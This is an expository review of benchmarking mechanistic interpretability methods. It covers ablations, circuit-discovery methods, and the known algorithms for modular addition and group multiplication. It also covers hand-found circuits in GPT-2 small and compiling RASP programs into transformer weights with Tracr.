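# Testing interpretability methods on networks with known algorithms: realistic training or a forced algorithm

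## Why interpretability methods need networks whose algorithm is known

Mechanistic interpretability studies a neural network's weights and internal activity to work out which algorithm the network runs. No one writes this algorithm; training produces it by adjusting the weights until the outputs are right. Researchers have built tools that automate part of the analysis. Given a network and a task, such a tool returns the parts of the network that supposedly carry out the task. These tools can be wrong, and measuring how often requires networks whose algorithm, the ground truth, is already known.

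Some test networks are trained in the ordinary way, with gradient descent fitting them only to inputs and correct outputs. Researchers can study such a network until its algorithm seems clear, but they are still inferring it. The alternative is a forced network, whose internal steps researchers choose in advance. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) uses a compiler to write the weights, while *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) uses an extra training loss to push networks towards a chosen algorithm. A forced network's algorithm is known, but the network may differ from ordinary ones in ways that help or hurt the method being tested.

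### Inside a transformer

Most of these networks are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words or, in toy tasks, single letters) and keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position. Each component reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back to it.

The components come in two sorts. An attention head moves information between positions: at each position it assigns weights to the positions up to that point and writes a weighted average of what it reads there. An MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron, the plain kind of neural network) transforms the vector at each position separately. One transformer layer consists of a set of heads followed by an MLP. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write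 the stream after layer $\ell$ as a running sum, which in shortened form is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector that encodes the input token, and $\text{Attn}_k$ is the combined output of the heads in layer $k$. Because the stream is a sum, an experimenter can remove or replace one term and let the later layers respond.

For example, frac_prevs, a small task from Lindner and colleagues, requires a network to output at each position the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input x, a, x, the correct outputs are 1, 1/2 and 2/3. A two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer can compute these fractions in at least two ways.

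In the compiled version, the first MLP writes a marker, is_x, at every position, with value 1 if the token is an x and 0 if not. The second-layer head then gives equal weight to all positions so far and averages their markers. If the first and third tokens are x's and the second is not, the third position gets (1 + 0 + 1)/3. The first head and the second MLP do nothing.

Another network could average first and then select. Its first layer does nothing. The second-layer head averages the token encodings, which gives two-thirds x and one-third a at the third position. The second MLP then picks out the x entry and writes it as the answer. Averaging and picking out an entry give the same result in either order, so the two networks agree on every input, and no test of inputs and outputs can tell them apart.

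### Circuits and ablations

Researchers call such routes circuits. They represent the network as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and MLP layers and whose edges are the connections between them. The circuit for a task is the set of nodes and edges that carries out the task. In the mark-then-average network, the circuit's nodes are the first MLP and the second-layer head.

Language models contain circuits too. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, give an example using the name "Dursley", which the network receives as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When "Mr D" appears again, two attention heads lead the network to predict "urs". The earlier head records, at the position of "urs", that the preceding token was "D", and the later head finds that record and raises the score of "urs". Searching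 for such circuits by hand is slow. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model often studied in circuit research, has 32,491 edges by the count of Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*.

To test whether a node matters, an experimenter replaces its output while the network runs and observes the network's final output. This replacement, called ablation, usually takes one of three forms. Zero ablation replaces the node's output with zeros, mean ablation uses its average over the data, and an interchange intervention, also called resample ablation, uses the value the same node takes on a different input.

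All three interventions change the output of the mark-then-average network when applied to its first MLP, but in different ways. Replacing the MLP's output with zeros sets every marker to "not an x", so the network outputs 0 at every position. Replacing it with the mean, in data where a quarter of the tokens are x, sets every marker and every output to 1/4. An interchange intervention that runs the network on x, a, x but takes the markers from a, x, x gives 0, 1/2, 2/3, the correct answer for a, x, x.

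The choice of replacement value matters because a network can break simply from receiving values it never produces itself. No real input produces a marker of 1/4, for example. Hanna and colleagues repeat a warning that zero ablation can ruin a model's output even when the ablated node is unimportant, though they consider mean ablation a reasonable substitute in practice. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer interchange interventions, arguing that zeros and means both take the network too far from activations it could have.

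Interchange interventions also support a more demanding claim than "this node matters". One writes the supposed algorithm down as a graph of variables, the high-level model. For mark-then-average, the tokens determine is_x, and is_x determines frac_prevs. One then states an alignment $\Pi$, which says which nodes of the network stand for which variable. The high-level model $M^H$ is a causal abstraction of the network $M^L$ if matching interventions give matching outputs. In the notation of Gupta and colleagues, for every base input $b$, source input $s$ and variable $V$,

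$$\text{IntInv}(M^H, b, s, V) = \text{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, \Pi(V))$$

where IntInv is the output on $b$ when $V$ (or the nodes standing for it) has the value it would take on $s$. The same should hold for several variables at once. If is_x maps to the first MLP, the mark-then-average network passes this test. The average-then-select network fails it: its first MLP is idle, so after the swap described above it still outputs 1, 1/2, 2/3, where the algorithm gives 0, 1/2, 2/3.

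### Four search methods and a way to score them

Circuit-discovery methods automate the search. They work from pairs of inputs, a clean one that brings out the behaviour and a corrupted one that changes it. For verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues pair "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet", which turns the expected verb from "are" to "is". Four methods matter most for what follows:

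- ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), from Conmy and colleagues, works backwards from the output and swaps the signal on one edge at a time for its corrupted value. It deletes the edge for good if this moves the output distribution less than a chosen threshold further from the original.
- Subnetwork probing (SP) uses gradient descent to learn a mask over the network's parts, with a loss that rewards accuracy and charges for every part kept. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, designed it to probe pre-trained language models, and Conmy and colleagues adapted it to circuits.
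- Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned into a search method, estimates the effect of swapping each edge without doing the swap. It multiplies the difference between corrupted and clean signal by the gradient of the loss, $(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$ for an edge from $u$ to $v$, and keeps the $k$ edges with the largest scores.
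- EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), from Hanna and colleagues, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. A gradient that happens to be flat at the clean input would otherwise hide an edge that matters.

Each of these methods has a setting that makes the resulting circuit larger or smaller (ACDC's threshold, SP's penalty per part, the number of edges kept), so a comparison at a single setting would be arbitrary. Conmy and colleagues treat the search as a classification problem in which each edge either belongs to the circuit or does not. Varying the setting from one extreme to the other traces a curve of the share of true edges found against the share of other edges wrongly included. The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the chance that the method ranks a random true edge above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is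 perfect.

Computing a method's AUROC requires a list of the true nodes. Suppose a method gives the true nodes of the mark-then-average network scores of 0.9 (first MLP) and 0.4 (second-layer head), and the idle nodes scores of 0.1 (first head) and 0.5 (second MLP). The true node scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a true node and an idle one, so the AUROC is 0.75.

### Why a good fit to behaviour is not enough

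Where no such list exists, researchers usually test the proposed circuit against the network's own behaviour. In the standard test, called faithfulness, they corrupt everything outside the circuit and check whether the network still does the task. Hanna and colleagues score faithfulness as $(m - b')/(b - b')$, where $b$ and $b'$ are the whole network's performance on clean and corrupted inputs and $m$ is its performance with only the circuit left intact. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone matches the whole network's performance on clean inputs.

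Wrong circuits can score well on faithfulness. The entire network is perfectly faithful, and so is the true circuit with any number of unused components added. A high-scoring circuit can also omit parts that the network uses. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits that recover at least 85% of performance from 1–2% of the edges, which is a sensible working standard but leaves room for missing parts. Barez and colleagues point out that a circuit sufficient on the test examples may miss backup pathways and edge cases.

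The test is also somewhat circular. ACDC decides which edges to keep by measuring how well the remaining graph reproduces the output, so if the search has run properly, the circuit is almost guaranteed to score well on nearly the same measurement. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the circuit is the true one. Gupta and colleagues consider the problem especially bad for automatic methods because such methods search for whichever subgraph scores highest.

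Causal abstraction is a harder test, but frac_prevs shows that it can mislead as well. Suppose an experimenter changes the alignment for the average-then-select network, mapping is_x to the second-layer head and frac_prevs to the second MLP. If the head's entire output on x, a, x is then replaced with its output on a, x, x, the network gives 0, 1/2, 2/3, exactly as the mark-then-average algorithm does when is_x changes in the same way. Every other swap of whole nodes matches too. An experimenter who stopped there would wrongly report, with a perfect score, that the network marks each x and then averages the marks.

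A finer intervention exposes the mistake. If the swap affects only the first position, the algorithm gives 0, 0, 1/3, because the missing mark lowers every later average. The network gives 0, 1/2, 2/3, because the swap leaves the tallies at later positions unchanged. But the experimenter has to think of that intervention, and in a network with thousands of connections there is always another one to try. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point that a successful alignment is necessary for an interpretation to be right but does not guarantee that the network implements the proposed algorithm.

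Careful researchers have proposed explanations that later proved incomplete or false. Barez and colleagues describe one case, involving small networks trained on group operations (which generalize addition and multiplication). In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed an explanation of the learned algorithm based on representation theory. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered one based on cosets. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both explanations were incomplete and gave a broader one that incorporated them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists other convincing interpretations that turned out to be false.

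Behavioural tests are still worth running, since failing them is evidence against a circuit, but they cannot show that the method that produced the circuit is reliable. Gupta and colleagues argue that this requires checking whether the method separates true circuits from false ones in practice. That check is possible only on networks whose true circuits are known.

Comparing a method's output with circuits that people found by hand can't settle whether the method is correct, because those circuits may themselves be wrong. On GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that the circuits from EAP and EAP-IG both overlapped heavily with hand-found ones, but EAP-IG's were more faithful. When overlap and faithfulness disagree like this, the method, the hand-found circuit or the faithfulness test could be at fault, and GPT-2 offers no independent way to tell which. Lindner and colleagues compare this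 to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a known shape.

### Two requirements that pull against each other

To be useful, a test network must therefore have an algorithm that the tester knows in as much detail as the output of the method being tested. For example, testing a method that returns edges requires a true list of edges. The network must also be realistic, meaning that it resembles ordinarily trained networks in whatever respects affect the method.

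How a test network needs to resemble ordinary networks depends on the method being tested. EAP relies on gradients, so unusually flat gradients in a test network could make it fail for a reason that has nothing to do with language models. ACDC uses no gradients and would be unaffected. Ordinary networks are also thought to store more features than they have dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions, which is called superposition. A test network that gives every variable its own dimension has no such overlaps, so it can't show whether a method designed to separate them works.

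It tends to be hard to know a network's algorithm and also keep its training realistic, because testers know the algorithm by constraining the network. Gradient descent can settle on any algorithm that lowers the loss. Removing that freedom tells testers which algorithm the network uses, but it may no longer be one that ordinary training would have found. If they loosen the constraint, the network may drift away from the stated algorithm. Lindner and colleagues ran into this when they used gradient descent to compress a compiled sorting network into fewer dimensions. The compressed network still sorted almost perfectly, but it appeared to encode one intermediate variable differently, so the compiler's description was no longer exact. The conflict isn't inevitable, since the same researchers note that training could, in principle, arrive at compiled weights.

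"Realistic" has two senses that are easily confused. The first concerns how the network got its weights, which gradient descent may have learned from the task alone, learned under an extra constraint, or not learned at all. The second concerns the finished network's properties, such as how its weights are distributed, whether it uses superposition, and how smoothly its output responds to small changes. A compiled network is unrealistic in the first sense by definition, but a better compiler might produce one with ordinary-looking internals. A network whose weights were all learned by gradient descent can still be unrealistic in the second sense if its loss included an unusual term.

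An interpretability method has only the finished network to work on, so how the network was made matters only as evidence of what properties it has. That evidence is useful because nobody has a complete list of the properties that affect interpretability methods, and ordinary training produces all of them, including the ones nobody has thought to check.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) gives some reason to take that worry seriously. It compares 61 model organisms, which are networks that researchers deliberately train to show a particular quirk. The models were built by seven training methods and matched for how strongly they show the quirk, but how interpretable they were still depended strongly on the training method, as well as on the quirk, the architecture and the way the training data were generated. The more realistic construction proposed in the paper often gave less interpretable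 models than the common shortcuts did. These networks have a known quirk but not a known algorithm, so the result does not carry over directly to circuit discovery. Still, it suggests that convenient ways of building test networks can make interpretability methods look better than they are.

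## Ordinarily trained networks: how well their algorithms are known

An ordinarily trained network can serve as a benchmark for interpretability methods if researchers first work out its algorithm, but the benchmark is only as reliable as their analysis. Researchers have done more of this analysis on modular addition than on any other task, so it gives a fair idea of how well anyone can know the algorithm of an ordinarily trained network.

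### Modular addition

Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12, as on a clock face. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 113. The network takes two numbers and outputs a score, called a logit, for each of the 113 possible answers. Training used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and a penalty on large weights. The network memorised those pairs quickly but began to get the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy grokking.

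According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network does trigonometry. It places each number on several circles at once. On the circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/P$ and $P$ is the modulus, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. The attention heads and the MLP combine these values into the cosine and sine of $w_k(a+b)$, using the standard identities for the sum of two angles. The last step compares the result with every candidate answer $c$:

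$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

The $\alpha_k$ are positive weights. Each cosine reaches its maximum, 1, when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo $P$, so the correct answer gets the highest total.

A small case shows why several frequencies help. Take $P = 7$, $a = 3$ and $b = 5$, so that the correct answer is 1. With equal weights, frequencies 1 and 2 give these scores:

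| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 and 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Frequency 1 alone puts the correct answer 0.38 ahead of its neighbours, and adding frequency 2 widens the lead to 1.60. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On frequency 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 would score 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer, because 8 × 14 is 112, one short of a full turn of 113. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and that wrong answer scores about 1.4.

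Several measurements support this account. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, shows that the embedding (the table of vectors for the input numbers) has appreciable strength at only six frequencies, five of which later layers use. The matrix that turns MLP activity into logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, and the rest is less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. Of the 512 MLP neurons, 433 closely follow a single frequency. The formula above accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits.

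Nanda and colleagues also removed each of the five frequencies from the logits in turn, and each removal made the loss much worse. Keeping only those five cut the loss by 70%, so the rest had been acting as noise. In the MLP, keeping only the activity along the ten directions halved the loss, while removing that activity raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing at random.

Few analyses of a trained network have this much support, but most of it concerns the MLP's inputs and outputs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that Nanda and colleagues never explained how the MLP computes the outputs from the inputs. Later disputes were about this computation.

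### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks modulo 59 and found what looked like a second algorithm. They gave the name Clock to the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues, in which the network multiplies the stored cosines and sines together, with the help of attention. In some of their own networks they fixed the attention weights at a constant, so that attention could not do any multiplying. All such a network can do before the MLP is add the two embeddings, or equivalently average them. The average of two points on a circle lies inside the circle:

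$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

The direction of this point from the centre depends on the sum $a+b$, which is what the network needs. Its distance from the centre depends on the difference $a-b$. The MLP then has to double the angle, and absolute values are enough for that, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. The resulting logits are those of the Clock multiplied by an extra factor:

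$$\Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

Zhong and colleagues called this the Pizza algorithm because the averages for each answer fall into two opposite slices. It works less well when the two numbers lie opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums are 8 and 10. Using several circles helps, since a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another.

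The extra factor makes it possible to tell the two algorithms apart. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network to a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for more than 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula for about 75%. They also compared how the logits respond to small changes in each of the two inputs, since these responses are the same in the Pizza but generally differ in the Clock. The two responses had an average similarity of 0.99 in the constant-attention network and 0.33 in an ordinary transformer. As they gradually increased attention, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at higher levels of attention.

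The task does not determine the algorithm, so a benchmark builder who trains a new network on modular addition has to analyse that particular network. Many such networks may not fit either description. Zhong and colleagues found circular embeddings in only 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained, and in 10%, 12% and 6% of those with two, three and four layers. Their cut-off was strict, so some of the remaining networks may have narrowly missed it. Others had embeddings shaped like lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of those networks for future study.

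### Revisions since 2023

Yip and colleagues opened up the MLP in constant-attention networks. They found that nearly every neuron has one main frequency, and that the neuron's output wave is shifted by twice as much as its input wave. If the input shift is $\varphi$, adding up many such neurons approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\Big[\cos\big(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\big)\Big]\cos(wc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

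ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve, as in numerical integration, and the rectangles add up to the cosine that the network needs.

The same analysis found a problem with the Pizza label. The logits of the supposed Pizza network fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, with an R² (share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86. Most neurons carry a weak second wave at twice their main frequency, which boosts the correct answer when a and b lie opposite each other, where the Pizza algorithm fails. Zhong and colleagues had noticed companion circles that compensate for this failure, but concluded that they hardly affected the final predictions. Their description was right about the largest part of the computation, but a smaller part changed the output enough to make the Clock formula fit better.

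McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of a single algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By that theorem, for example, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 identify any number from 0 to 90. A remainder of 3 after division by 7 narrows the number to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and a remainder of 10 after division by 13 then leaves only 10. In their account, each neuron narrows down the answer in a similar but less exact way. It responds to a band of numbers that lie close together on its own circle, and the bands at different frequencies overlap at the correct answer. The paper's own theorem also explains why a few frequencies are enough. For addition modulo 113, if every frequency has equal weight, four frequencies drawn at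 random have at least a 50% chance of putting the correct answer at least 0.4 ahead of all others.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice" in trained networks. They grouped neurons by frequency and examined the signals entering each group. In a Clock network published by Zhong and colleagues, more than 99% of the variation in a group lay in two dimensions and formed the filled disc that comes from averaging two points on a circle, whereas the Clock should produce only the rim. They then trained 703 networks of each type and found almost the same distribution of wave shifts with constant attention as with learned attention.

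That seriously challenges the Clock as Zhong and colleagues described it, but it comes from largely the same group as the unified account, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other. The challenge also concerns the signals entering the MLP. Nanda and colleagues had shown that the cosine and sine of the summed angle are present in the MLP's output, which is compatible with either explanation.

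According to He, Wang and colleagues (2026), earlier work had not fully explained how the neurons combine into a solution. Their paper, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, claims a "full mechanistic interpretation" of two-layer networks without attention. A single neuron gives a noisy signal, but in their trained networks the neurons at each frequency have evenly spread shifts, so the noise cancels.

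The cancellation is easy to follow if each neuron squares its input, which is the case that He and colleagues treat in their theory. A neuron with shift $\varphi$ receives $\cos(wa+\varphi)+\cos(wb+\varphi)$, squares it, and sends it to answer $c$ with weight $\cos(wc+2\varphi)$. Averaging over all shifts removes every term that still contains $\varphi$ and leaves

$$\cos^2\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

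This is the Pizza formula with a square in place of the absolute value. Summing it over all frequencies gives a peak at $c = a+b$ and two peaks about half as high at $c = 2a$ and $c = 2b$. The sum is still largest at the correct answer, but He and colleagues call it a "flawed" indicator of that answer. Their experiments use ReLU neurons, so this part of the theory describes networks similar but not identical to the ones they trained.

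The number of frequencies also depends on the learning rule. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares networks that learned addition modulo 31 under different rules. Networks trained with standard backpropagation needed an average of 6.7 frequencies to recover 95% of their accuracy, while those trained with an alternative rule called DFC needed 9.3.

Two parts of the original account have held up through all these revisions: the network relies on a small set of frequencies, and its logits roughly follow the cosine formula. The account of the steps in between has changed several times. A modular addition network is therefore a reasonable test for methods that look for the directions in which a network stores information, because the frequencies are a stable answer to check against. It is a much weaker test for methods meant to recover the computation inside the MLP. An answer key written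 in 2023 would have contradicted a correct description of the integration step, or at least contained nothing to compare it with.

### Multiplying permutations

The algorithm that networks learn for group multiplication has been harder to determine. A common version of the task uses S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements, a and b, and must output ab, the result of doing b and then a. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which takes its set-up from Stander and colleagues, trains on 40% of the 14,400 pairs and tests on the other 8,640.

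*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai et al., 2023) extended the modular addition algorithm to groups in general. It proposed that the network represents each element $a$ as a matrix $\rho(a)$, chosen so that multiplying matrices matches multiplying elements: $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. The network then scores each candidate $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c)^{-1}$, which is largest when $c$ is $ab$. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, the same cosine as before.

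Stander and colleagues, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), gave a different account based on cosets. A coset is the set formed by multiplying every member of a subgroup by a fixed element. Suppose that b moves the object in place 4 to place 2, and a moves whatever is in place 2 to place 5. Then ab moves the object in place 4 to place 5. Only 24 of the 120 rearrangements do this, and those 24 form a coset. Knowing where ab moves the objects in four of the five places identifies it completely. McCracken and colleagues report that Stander and colleagues studied networks trained under the same conditions as Chughtai's, and they regard the coset circuits as refuting the claim that one matrix-based algorithm covers all groups.

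Two careful teams could disagree about such similar networks because their accounts can predict exactly the same outputs. Suppose the matrices are 5 × 5 grids of zeros and ones that show where each object goes. The trace then counts the places at which c and ab agree. A network that uses cosets to check all five places and counts the matches would give every candidate the same score as the trace does. Fitting a formula to the logits can't show which account is right, so a researcher has to look at how individual neurons behave.

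Wu and colleagues tried to settle the matter with proofs. Their broader explanation includes parts of both accounts, and in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* they used it to prove lower bounds on a network's accuracy with less computation than running every input would take. For S₅, they guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. These results are good evidence that their account captures structure the other two missed. But more than half of the networks have no guarantee at that level, and a benchmark would have to exclude them or justify its answers for them another way.

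### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

Researchers have scored circuit discovery against circuits found by hand in GPT-2 small, a much larger network. The best known of these, which Wang and colleagues traced, handles indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Gupta and colleagues describe a simplified version in which one head detects the repeated name, a second passes this information on, and a third raises the scores of every other name.

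Conmy and colleagues, and later Syed and colleagues, scored their search methods against circuits that people had found by hand, which they treated as the correct answer. Gupta and colleagues consider such circuits laborious to produce and possibly unreliable, and they trained a small network to follow the simplified IOI circuit.

The IOI circuit may not be a reliable answer key. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) cites work by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso showing that the circuit can fail systematically on harmless inputs. It also cites evidence that the circuits for individual IOI prompts fall into several families, so a single list for the whole task may fail to distinguish different routes. The problem extends beyond IOI, since many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are both sufficient and necessary.

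One error in the answer key can distort a method's score. Suppose three of six heads belong to the true circuit, but a human analyst overlooks one of them. A perfect method ranks all three true heads at the top, but if it ranks the overlooked head first, its AUROC against the analyst's list is 0.75. A worse method that misses the same head as the analyst can score 1.

Such shared mistakes are quite likely. People found the early circuits by ablating components one at a time, and ACDC automates much the same procedure. If another component takes over when one is ablated, both the analyst and ACDC may wrongly label the ablated component unimportant. Their agreement is then a poor reason to trust either result, because it comes from using similar tools.

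Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that several different lists of edges can describe the same behaviour about equally well. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits for the same copying task from five Pythia language models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), varying only the frequency of the tokens in the training data. The circuits differed, even between repeated runs under the same conditions. But edges that appeared only for rare tokens, for example, also helped with common ones, and in the four larger models a core of edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. If IOI behaves in the same way, a method could return a good circuit and still score lower because it differs from the one the analyst chose.

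The way researchers check hand-found circuits can hide these problems. Most studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component during the test, including connections the circuit does not list. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the listed connections. The figure comes from their own circuits, so it does not measure the error in the IOI circuit. But it means a good score on the more lenient test is only weak evidence that an edge list is accurate.

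### How completely can anyone know a small network?

Defenders of testing on ordinarily trained networks can reply that GPT-2 is too big, and that with enough work people can understand a small network almost completely. Research on networks trained to do modular addition offers some support, because revisions to the explanations have mostly added detail or combined earlier ones, and researchers can check any explanation on every possible input.

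However, anyone can run all 3,481 input pairs modulo 59 and confirm that the MLP doubles the angle without knowing how it does so. Yip and colleagues therefore set a harder test. They used their explanation to put an upper limit on the MLP's error by examining its weights instead of running every input, in a number of steps that grows only in proportion to the size of the network. This works only if the explanation has identified real structure in the weights.

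The explanation by Yip and colleagues passed, but not by a wide margin. For the four main frequencies of the network they studied most closely, the guaranteed limits on the relative error were 48% to 70%, while the actual errors were 3% to 5%, so the guarantees were more than ten times too loose. They attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of how the network arranges its rectangles under the curve. By this measure, people understand the MLP of one of the best-studied small networks fairly well, but their understanding is not yet close to complete.

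The explanation also fits some networks better than others. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting points. In 100 of them, the main input and output frequencies matched for every neuron. Of those 100, 78 came close to doubling the shift at every main frequency, and 54 had shifts that were spread roughly evenly.

Convincing evidence that a network is almost completely understood would therefore have to include a guaranteed error bound close to the network's actual error. The bound would have to apply to the network in the benchmark, not one trained from a different random start. The explanation would also have to cover the weak parts of the computation, since the faint second wave in the Pizza networks was enough to change which formula fitted best. It should also predict the results of interventions that were not used to build it.

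Without evidence of this kind, researchers can misread even a tiny network. In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced one that appeared to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. It looked like a clean example of computation in superposition, in which neurons share the work of many functions. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025) traced the network's advantage to noise in the residual stream, which had accidentally mixed the inputs into the target outputs. The network relied on this mixing, and its advantage disappeared when the mixing was removed. Using the network to test whether a method can untangle computation in superposition would therefore have meant scoring the method against a mechanism that was probably not there.

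The small size of these networks also limits their usefulness. The main network of Nanda and colleagues has only five nodes (four attention heads and an MLP), and the algorithm uses all of them. Two heads compute waves at particular frequencies, the other two strengthen the signal from the embedding, and the MLP does the rest of the computation. A node-level AUROC is undefined because there are no unused nodes to rank below the used ones. A test on edges is slightly more informative, because the connections that bypass the MLP hardly matter, but there are so few edges that a method could do well by luck. GPT-2 small has enough parts to make the search hard, but its circuits are not nearly as well known.

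## Compiling a program into a transformer's weights

Researchers can avoid reverse-engineering a network by writing its algorithm first, as a short program, and having a compiler turn the program into weights.

### RASP, a programming language for transformers

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a language for such programs. Its operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A program starts with two sequences, the input tokens and their positions (called indices), and builds other sequences of the same length from them.

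Elementwise operations do the work of MLP layers. They compute a new entry at each position from the entries already there, so adding 1 to the indices 0, 1, 2 gives 1, 2, 3. Moving information between positions is the job of attention, and in RASP it takes two operations. Select compares positions in pairs and fills a table with ones and zeros to show which positions each position reads from. Aggregate then averages the values at the selected positions. The frac_prevs program uses each of these operations once:

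```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input x, a, c, x, the first line gives the markers 1, 0, 0, 1. The second line selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third line averages the markers over each row of the resulting table:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\1&1&1&0\\1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}\ \text{with markers}\ (1,0,0,1)\ \text{gives}\ \left(1,\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\tfrac12\right)$$

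RASP also has an operation called selector_width, which counts the ones in each row of a table. If the table marks pairs of positions with equal tokens, the count is the number of times each token occurs, so "hello" gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

The language leaves out steps that a transformer cannot perform. For example, a program can't repeat an operation a number of times that depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. This allowed Weiss and colleagues to work out from a program how many layers and heads a transformer would need to run it, but they did not produce the weights. Lindner and colleagues did so two years later with their compiler, Tracr.

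### Six steps from program to weights

Tracr accepts a slightly restricted form of RASP. The programmer has to label each variable as categorical or numerical. Tracr stores a categorical variable as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and a 0 in the dimension for every other possible value. It stores a numerical variable as a value along a single dimension. Programs can't join two selectors with "and" or "or", and every input has to begin with a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token.

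The compiler then works in six steps, which for frac_prevs go as follows:

1. Tracr turns the program into a graph. The tokens determine is_x, and is_x and the indices together determine frac_prevs.
2. It lists the values that each variable can take. This is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed. The variable is_x can be 0 or 1, and for inputs of up to three tokens frac_prevs can be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. For some programs the lists include values that never occur.
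3. It translates each operation into a component, independently of the rest. The elementwise operation becomes an MLP, and the select and aggregate operations together become an attention head.
4. It assigns the components to layers. The MLP has to come before the head that reads its output, but every layer starts with attention. The network therefore needs two layers, with an idle head at the start and an idle MLP at the end. Tracr uses rules of thumb for this step, so the arrangement is always correct but not always the most compact.
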